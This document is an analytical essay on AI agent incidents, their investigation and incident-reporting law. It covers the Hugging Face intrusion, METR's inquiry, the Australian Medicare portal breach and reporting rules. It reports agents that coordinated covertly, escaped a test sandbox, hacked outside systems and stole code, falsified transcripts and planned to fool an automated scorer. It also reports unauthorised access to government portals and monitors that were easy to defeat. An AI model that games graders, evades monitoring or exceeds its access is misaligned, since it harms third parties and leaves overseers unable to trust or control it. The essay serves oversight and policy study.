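Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. Their figures are a weak guide to how much of each to require, because the classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and better audit methods may exist. The study also didn't vary audit length or access to logs, although the researchers suggest both as extensions. Time and logs mattered a great deal in the best-documented investigation of an AI agent incident so far.

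### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, without access to the open internet. According to its technical report, the agents instead left messages for one another on an internal service and got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, the processes that handle datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

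Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's systems, and the following day the company found evidence that its agents were involved. It said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI had the agents' records throughout, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the company didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened.

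### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use.

The agreement covered seven questions. The investigators could ask which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms.

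OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which METR says OpenAI assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample could show how agents attacked, but not what share of the agents on the message board took part in the attack, because it left out many that did not. METR raised the missing data in its draft report, and OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. Because the two sets overlapped, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts in total, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

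With the fuller data, METR found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Joining was therefore normal behaviour for these agents in this situation.

Nobody could have read all the material, because many transcripts ran to several million tokens. If each had only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript. Reading all of them would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked selected passages themselves.

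Using GPT-5.6 Sol to review the transcripts was a serious weakness, because it was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The AI reviewer's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the plan.

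The AI reviewers made ordinary mistakes too. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Some results also depended heavily on how the investigators phrased the question. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while a looser search found around 50%. METR saw no sign that the AI reviewers were lying but doubts that it would have noticed. Repeating a sample of the work with another company's model would have helped check for bias and deception.

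### Two accounts of one attack

OpenAI and METR both published their reports on 26 August, and METR had not seen OpenAI's beforehand. The reports differ most clearly on motive. OpenAI presents the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the benchmark's tasks. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task within hours of finding one another, two days before the main attack. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

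The agents were wrong about this. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't check how they got their answers, so according to METR, they could have submitted the ones they already had and received full marks.

The difference in motive affects which remedies make sense. If the agents had been looking for solutions, OpenAI could have removed much of the temptation by keeping solutions out of reach. That wouldn't have helped with agents that already had the answers and were trying to disguise how they got them.

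The reports also seem to disagree about the agents' records. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found falsified entries in some of the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both could be right if the graders and monitors read a different copy of the records, but someone who read only OpenAI's report would have had no reason to ask whether the copies differed.

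Forlini notes that OpenAI's report left out the agents' prompt and the examples of their messages that OpenAI staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference earlier in August. METR filled part of this gap by publishing many agent messages and short extracts from the agents' reasoning. It also reported that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended method, which rules out the possibility that they had not been told.

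OpenAI's report is better on the causes and the early warnings. OpenAI traced the improvised messaging to training in May. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to agents using the same internal service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI also found that its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one, which supports METR's view that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

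Two other claims in OpenAI's account have no outside confirmation, and METR's agreement did not allow it to examine them. The company says that training sometimes rewarded agents for probing off-limits systems, and that this probing became more common during one training run. It also reports preliminary experiments in which the instructions and software used in its commercial coding product cut the tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. The second claim matters more to the public because it suggests that the agents customers use are much safer than those in the test.

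### What the terms left out

Shortly before agreeing terms with OpenAI, METR had published its own proposal for investigating serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access it wanted, which was considerably more than it got:

| What METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
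| Complete transcripts or working copies of the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested a narrower initial one to establish basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI make sense as that initial stage, but investigators couldn't determine in that time whether OpenAI's remedies address the cause.

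The review period also excluded the first messages in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued until 19 July. Although the period formally began on 26 June, METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July. It also could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI had handled the incident.

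OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the main research model, so neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could use it. That is a reasonable precaution after an attack, but it prevented the most informative experiment, putting the same model in a similar situation with one thing changed. OpenAI could have kept a copy in a sealed environment for the investigators.

OpenAI used its right to redact the published report in several places. It limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the main agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100, and removed details about how the research model was trained. METR states at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

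This statement makes the report much stronger evidence, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose investigators find a serious fault 80% of the time when one exists, and never report one that doesn't exist. A report of no serious faults is then five times as likely from a company that has none as from a company that has one (1 / 0.2). If the company can secretly delete half of the serious findings, the probability of a clean report from a faulty company rises from 20% to 60%, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. A reader who started at even odds would be 83% confident that the company has no serious fault after the first kind of report and 62.5% confident after the second. An honest statement about redactions restores most of the difference, because readers learn that something important is missing.

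Pressure on an investigator can be harder to see than a deleted paragraph. METR says its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It admits that this concern influenced its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone. Readers therefore have more reason to rely on the report's counts and quotations than on its praise for OpenAI's openness. METR's concern isn't unreasonable, because OpenAI had invited it voluntarily and a hostile report might have discouraged the next company from sharing its transcripts.

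### Looking before an incident

Investigators can also examine a company before anything has gone badly wrong. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to non-public information about how the companies used them, for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by leaving a test environment, inventing results or hiding what they had done.

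METR (2026) compares the incidents on two scales. Overreach measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness measures what it did to avoid detection. The two call for different responses. If the refund agent openly recorded an unapproved £250 payment, a payment block would be enough to prevent a repeat. If it also invented an approval, the shop would have to doubt its other records.

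The count of 44 incidents depends on how many runs people examined and how closely, so it is not a failure rate. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites the report's finding that 16% of successful runs on the hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating. That figure is a proper proportion, but it leaves out failed attempts to cheat.

METR also placed one of its researchers, David Rein, inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses that a misbehaving model could exploit. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), he found that agents had very broad permissions, that some computing jobs ran outside the monitoring system and that the monitors were easy to defeat. But the models could not yet do meaningful damage because they were so bad at other necessary steps. METR concluded that models at all four companies could start small unauthorised operations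 of their own. Outside tests could have revealed some of the models' incompetence, but not the unmonitored jobs.

### Who chooses, pays and edits

Rein was an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works temporarily inside a developer with access closer to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a large consultancy. Goyal and colleagues contrast audits by a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and audits by many outsiders with more independence but less access. They also cite an October Reuters report on a dispute over what independent reviews make public.

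Large consultancies have staff and experience that small non-profits lack, but they may also have more to lose. If a firm earns money by helping clients adopt a developer's models, it could lose work from both the developer and those clients after reporting a damaging finding. Refusing payment for the evaluation wouldn't remove that conflict. It would help if evaluators published all their income from the developer, including from unrelated work, and assigned different staff to the evaluation and the other work.

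An investigator can depend on a company that doesn't pay it, as METR did with OpenAI. OpenAI chose when to invite METR, which questions it could ask and which data it received. A company with several possible investigators could also pick the one it expects to be most lenient, and the public would never hear from the others.

The law can take some of these choices away from companies. Goyal and colleagues cite laws that require audits or related assessments, including a New York City law on automated hiring tools, enforced since July 2023, and a California law on companion chatbots and children's safety, which the governor approved on 10 September 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require audits of frontier AI companies. The Hugging Face incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's existing law on frontier models,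 let alone an investigation.

A legal duty to have an audit does not make the auditor independent if the company still chooses and pays the auditor, because a strict one may lose the contract the following year. A regulator could instead assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on the industry. It could also set the rules on access and redaction before an incident, when nobody yet knows which facts will be embarrassing. The company could still object to publishing a trade secret, but an independent adjudicator would decide, and the report would mark every redaction.

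The refund shop could adopt a smaller version of this by letting its payment provider choose the investigator and agreeing in advance that only customers' details and fraud rules may stay secret. This would take far less work than the inquiry at OpenAI. Matching at most 2,000 large refunds with their approvals, at two minutes each, would take about 67 hours. Interviewing the employees named on the approvals might take another day or two, and an employee might say she had never seen the refunds signed with her key.

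## Reporting failures to those affected and to the public

Suppose a shop's AI agent used an employee's key to sign refunds she never saw, and to record that she had reviewed claims it refused. The shop has to decide whom to tell. Some customers with faulty kettles got no refund, although nobody had read their claims. They don't know that anything went wrong, so they have no reason to ask for a second decision until the shop tells them.

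An incident is an event in which an agent's action caused harm or was a significant breach. A near miss is a breach that could have caused harm but did not, such as an unapproved £250 refund that the payment provider stopped. However, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats near misses as one kind of incident, and notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. In law, the definition determines which failures a company has to report.

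### From detection to a public account

Reporting has up to five stages. The operator detects an incident, then attributes it by working out which agent acted, on whose systems and under what instructions. It then notifies the affected party, notifies an authority and publishes an account. Outsiders sometimes complete the first two stages before the operator says anything, as they did with the German wiki.

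Affected parties need to be told first because they may have to act. An organisation whose systems an agent has entered needs the times of access, the files and passwords the agent obtained, and a list of anything it left behind. The organisation can then change the passwords and search its own records before the logs expire. The shop's payment provider needs the list of false approvals on the same day so it can stop further payments. The refused customers can wait a few days, but they need to know which claim went wrong and how to get a new decision.

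To warn others and compare cases, an authority needs to know the agent's version, its task, how the operator discovered the problem and what stopped it. A first notice can omit some of this. Public disclosure can usually wait until the affected party has closed any security hole. The public then needs to know what happened, who was harmed, what the company has changed and what it still doesn't know.

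How soon a failure is reported also depends on whether one counts from the failure or from its detection. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false police tip and told the Philadelphia police in early October. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months. Most of that time had passed before Anthropic detected the tip.

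### The Medicare statistics portal

The breach of an Australian health statistics portal is one of the few cases with a public date for nearly every stage. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model it did not intend to release. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model had difficulty finding the answer and took actions the company had not authorised. It gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the government agency Services Australia.

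The model ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI says it found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that Australian officials supported part of this account, explaining that the portal holds aggregate figures and is separate from the systems for individual Medicare claims.

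| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gains access to the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing old training and test runs | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the government | 84 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 98 |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises and describes the breaches | 103 |
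| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary inquiry | 110 |

Detection took about two-thirds of the 84 days. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review earlier runs. That review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. The amount of data helps explain why the search took weeks, but not why OpenAI took nearly four more to give notice after finding the breach. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation.

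The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that the notice then went to a generic inbox that somebody checked only once a day. That alone may have caused only a day's delay, but a public inbox is a poor place to send a warning about stolen credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, would have been a more sensible first contact, and it later helped with the forensic investigation.

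The delay could also have destroyed evidence. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga points out that organisations typically keep such logs for 90 days. If Services Australia did the same, it had six days left to save the records from 18 June. He advises organisations to make sure AI companies know whom to contact. This is reasonable for a company that uses AI agents, but Services Australia was not running this one and had little reason to expect a warning from OpenAI.

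OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian bodies. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model obtained system configuration and job logs. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to get past access controls failed, and the material that agents did download appears to have been public. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents retrieved reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible, because that depends on the department's own access policies. OpenAI couldn't have settled this question by investigating alone, which shows why an operator shouldn't wait to report until it understands everything.

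In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the breaches and its response. It promised the affected agencies technical support and a task force with independent experts, and said it had added network restrictions and monitoring. At the hearing, Kwon promised immediate notice and regular updates in future, and said OpenAI was checking its agents' test activity back to November 2025. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he told the inquiry that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

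Nine days later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, described a weaker commitment. He said the company contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident. The Straits Times notes that he gave no deadline. A company could keep this promise and still repeat the August delay if it isn't confident until its investigation is over.

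### The Agent Incident Ledger

Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI systems, compiled the Agent Incident Ledger to compare how companies disclose incidents involving AI agents. By 30 October 2026, it contained 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. The ledger includes only publicly reported incidents in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator did not intend.

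The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, and the median from discovery to disclosure was 20. The gap suggests that slow detection was a larger problem than slow disclosure, as it was in Australia, although subtracting one median from the other doesn't give the median detection time, because the two may come from different incidents. Security controls caught only 11 of the 59 incidents.

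The disclosures also left out much of what another company would need to learn from them. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that 24% (about 14 incidents) fully disclosed the root cause and 12% (about 7) gave the exact model and version. Without the version, an operator that uses the same developer's models can't tell whether its own agent has the fault. Manifold found no published transcripts, although METR's report on Hugging Face quoted extracts.

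Manifold sells protection from misbehaving agents, so it benefits if such incidents seem common and companies seem secretive about them. Others can check the dates against the original disclosures, but deciding whether a root cause was "fully" disclosed takes judgement.

The ledger can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident or how many incidents stayed secret. A company that investigates its old records and publishes what it finds will also appear in the ledger more often than one that never looks. The number of incidents also depends on the counting method. Mitiga's chief operating officer attributes roughly 30 disclosed accounts between July and October to the four largest American disclosers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and thinks the true number is probably over 80.

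The 70-day median is probably too low an estimate for all incidents. Suppose companies disclosed half of their incidents after 30 days and the other half after 200. A ledger compiled in October could contain only the quick half of the incidents that began in August. The slow half would appear the following spring, and incidents that companies never disclosed would not appear.

### Legal duties to report

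No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breaches, according to Fischer and Presta, so US reporting duties come mainly from state laws. The table compares three of these laws with the EU AI Act's rule for the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55).

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", mostly defined by death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour case |
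| New York, RAISE Act (from the beginning of 2027) | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | DIGIT, the state agency that monitors incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from the beginning of 2027) | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident", such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

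These reports may never reach the public. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Before officials share a report with other parts of government, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but only with anonymised and aggregated information. The EU does not require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident with the rest of the industry, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

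Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its agent has broken into. If OpenAI had discovered the Medicare breach on 15 August and a law had required it to notify Services Australia within 72 hours, the agency would have heard by 18 August, 61 days after the access instead of 84. With a 15-day limit, it would have heard within 73 days. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten the delay before discovery, which in this example is about two months, and it may give a company a reason not to look very hard for breaches.

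### Why Hugging Face fell below the threshold

GovAI reports that California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one as a result of tampering with or stealing a model's weights and the other as a result of losing control of the model. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The agents stole code and gained access to a company's systems, but nobody was hurt and the known losses were far below $1 billion.

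The fourth kind comes closest to covering this case, and it requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records during a test meant to measure hacking skill, so the exclusion might not apply. But METR found that the agents reasoned about misleading an automatic scorer, and it is reasonable to doubt that this made a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer makes this judgement first, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

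In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office. Fischer and Presta say the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident at all, because the attack caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Under the European Commission's guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding. The AI Office may therefore have to decide what counts as a reportable incident before it can decide whether OpenAI reported enough.

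These laws also contain little about agents run by ordinary businesses. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York for defining its law's scope by the money and computing power used to train a model. They would define it by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it operates, and would extend reporting to the companies that deploy it. In the legislative findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature concedes that models from smaller companies may also need legislation in future.

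The refund shop falls outside all four laws, but British data protection law could require it to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware that its agent had sent one customer's address to another. If the breach put the first customer at high risk, the shop would also have to tell her without undue delay. No equivalent rule covers a false record that somebody had reviewed her claim.

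### Washington's demands and guidance

The US government moved towards wider reporting in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a series of unintended actions by its models. In one case, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

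The Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's task force on advanced AI, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for labs to report incidents. Until Congress passes a law, it is unclear what could happen to a company that ignores the demand. It is also unclear whether "immediately" means as soon as a company suspects an incident or only after it has reached a firm conclusion.

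On 16 October, the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises their definition of a control incident as one or more agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. A control near miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

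This definition is much broader than California's because it would cover the visa applications, even though they did no apparent damage. It is narrower in that an action is not a control incident if the agent was obeying an instruction an attacker hid in a web page, since the agencies treat that action as instructed. The distinction helps researchers who want to know how agents misbehave on their own, but it makes no difference to a customer whose address the refund agent has sent to a stranger.

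The last three practices cover reporting. A company should notify every party whose systems its agent compromised, including those the agent only used to reach its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their incident responders. It should meet its legal duties to report, then voluntarily send further details of incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should, as early as feasible, share details with the public "where appropriate," a qualifier that leaves them a great deal of discretion.

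### GovAI's proposals

GovAI would turn much of this into law. It recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable attribution of agents' actions, rules on which data developers must preserve, and a safe harbour pilot for companies that report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, and regulators would check that they did.

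There is a strong case for including training and testing, because the breaches at Hugging Face and in Australia both happened during those stages. The case for preserving data is also strong, since METR couldn't run the main model from the Hugging Face attack. Under the federal practices, companies should keep model weights, intermediate versions, test environments, logs and rejected tool calls to the extent necessary for an investigation. The National Law Review warns that companies will have to reconcile this with their duties to minimise personal data. A legal rule could help by requiring a company to keep everything for a fixed period after a suspected incident and only a limited set of records the rest of the time.

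### Help for attackers

A detailed report of how an agent broke into a system could help criminals do the same, especially if other organisations have the same flaw. This is a good reason to tell affected parties first and leave the method out of the public version until they have fixed the flaw. Software companies already handle vulnerabilities roughly this way. Jack Nelson, head of information security at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that the public catalogue of known security flaws was an imperfect but decent model for reports about agents.

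The risk of helping attackers is a weak reason to withhold everything. The date of a breach, the kind of data involved, the model's version and the number of organisations affected are of little use to an attacker. OpenAI's statement on Australia gave most of these details without instructions that anyone could easily follow.

OpenAI lets the organisations affected by its older incidents decide whether it names them publicly. This protects a small company that fears for its reputation, and may make it more willing to cooperate. It works less well for a public agency that holds other people's data, because citizens also have an interest in knowing that the agency was affected, and the agency might choose not to be named to avoid embarrassment.

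### Early reports that turn out to be wrong

A company can send a first notice of a failure before it knows the cause. The notice can say that an agent apparently entered a particular system on a particular day and that the company is still investigating. European and British data protection law already allows companies to supply information in phases. Companies often want to finish investigating before they report, and they may be right to wait before explaining causes. OpenAI and METR still disagreed about the motive for the Hugging Face attack six weeks after it, so an explanation from the first few days might well have been wrong.

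Lehane says that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know as soon as the company does. For the affected party, the decision depends on the cost of a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the breach really happened, *C* the cost of checking and *L* the loss that early notice would prevent if the breach is real. Early notice is worthwhile when:

p × L > C

Suppose an agency would need two days of work to check whether it was affected, and losing the logs would create twenty days of work. Early notice is then worthwhile once the probability that the agency was affected exceeds 10%, long before most companies would call themselves confident. The threshold for a public announcement would be much higher, because a false one could harm an innocent organisation and is hard to retract.

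### Punishing candour

Reporting a failure can create legal risk for the company involved. Hoefer observes that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The National Law Review suggests having a lawyer direct investigations, where appropriate, to preserve legal protection against disclosure. That is sensible advice for a company, but it could keep the most informative documents from outsiders.

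Penalties can give a company a financial reason to hide an incident. Suppose outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering an incident, and the company would pay £1 million if it reported the incident or £2 million if it was caught hiding it. Silence would cost £600,000 on average, so a company that cared only about money would say nothing. A regulator could change this by cutting the penalty for prompt reporting to below £600,000 or raising the penalty for concealment above about £3.3 million. Outside researchers who search public traces also help by raising the chance of discovery.

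A safe harbour takes the first of these approaches. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed protecting companies from legal liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. It also suggested that companies pay a deposit and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith.

Protection that stopped a regulator from using a report as evidence for a fine would encourage candour, with only a modest drawback. But if it cancelled the company's liability for the incident itself, Services Australia, or a customer of the refund shop, would have to pay for somebody else's mistake. The protection should end if the company reports late without good reason or leaves out facts it knew, and it should not apply to the notice owed to the affected party. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US law against hacking requires proof of intent, so companies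 whose agents act on their own may already have little to fear from prosecutors.

### Too many reports

Near misses are much more common than serious harm, which makes them informative but hard to manage. Suppose 1,000 shops each run an agent that handles 50,000 requests a month, and one request in 1,000 is a near miss. The authority would receive 50,000 reports a month. Spending half an hour on each would take about 150 full-time employees, who might overlook the few reports that revealed a new danger.

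A threshold based on severity would reduce the number of reports, but the Hugging Face incident shows what happens when legislators set it too high. It makes more sense to require a full report when an agent enters someone else's system, deceives its operator or gets past a control that should have stopped it, whether or not any harm follows. For other failures, operators could submit monthly counts in fixed categories. The shop might report 50 unapproved refunds that its payment provider had blocked, along with the agent's version and the total number of requests. Readers could then calculate how often the failure occurs, which they can't do with the ledger's 59 incidents.

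Slides from an industry group, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), similarly separate formal reports of qualifying incidents from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. Routine near misses fit better in the continuous exchange, provided that companies can't use it to avoid formal reporting.

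Counts are comparable only if companies count the same way. Matias and Zhang warn that transparency will be unreliable without standards for reporting and analysing incidents, and they recommend making reports easier to submit. The refund shop could fill in a short form with fixed categories, but it could hardly preserve model weights or investigate a rented model, so the developer would have to supply that part of the report.

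## When visible failures lead to safer agents

Suppose the shop publishes what its agent did with the employee's key, apologises, and pays the customers it wrongly refused. None of this makes the agent safer. The shop still has to find the cause, choose a fix, check that it works, and tell other operators whose agents might have the same fault. Each of these steps can fail even when everybody knows about the incident.

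### From a failure to a correction

An operator may stop looking once it finds a plausible cause. The refund agent could use the key because someone had stored it where the agent could read it. But perhaps the agent used it because the shop had told it to close every claim within an hour and employees took two hours to give approval. If the shop only moves the key, the agent still has a reason to avoid waiting for approval.

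A problem can also disappear before anyone understands it. In May, OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for one another on an internal service. According to One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* (2026), OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt the service after a separate security incident, but the people responsible did not understand what the agents were using them for. The agents later began leaving messages again, and in July they used the service to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face.

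An operator correcting a failure has to decide how general to make the fix. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, accepts monitoring as an extra layer of defence but argues that repeatedly patching the latest symptom leaves the underlying fault in place. David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned, similarly thinks the company fixes problems only once they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He thinks it should learn from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering.

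Narrow patches are still worth making, and the shop should move the key today. *v and v takes on pacing the frontier*, a forum post about verification, goes further and proposes testing against an explicit map of situations, so that each failure adds new dimensions to the map and new tests. For the refund agent, the dimensions might be the kind of credential the agent can reach, the length of the wait for approval and the size of the claim. The shop would then test whether the agent misuses a manager's password when a £900 claim has waited all day, even though that has never happened.

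The third step, checking the correction, is easy to get wrong because operators tend to act after an unusually bad month. Suppose the agent averages 10 reported breaches a month but has 17 in May by chance. The shop rewrites the system prompt, and there are 10 in June. Reports have fallen by 41%, but they would probably have fallen about as much if the shop had done nothing.

A repeatable test is more reliable, and OpenAI often turns a failure it has found into a fixed set of test cases for later models. But it warns that a simulation realistic enough for one generation may look obviously artificial to the next. A later model may then score better because it is better at recognizing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because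 of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

The last step is to tell other developers what was learned. OpenAI's models attacked a real organisation during a test involving the company Irregular, and AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* lists an Anthropic evaluation with Irregular in which Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly compromised a real company's production systems. Competing developers can evidently share a weakness through a supplier, so if either case had become known sooner, it might have protected the other developer.

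### What happened after a public audit

The clearest test of whether companies improve their products after being publicly named comes from face analysis, several years before the current generation of agents. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++) labelled people as male or female in 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. The products made by far the most errors on women with darker skin.

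Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, about six months after publication, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Repeat audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
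| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

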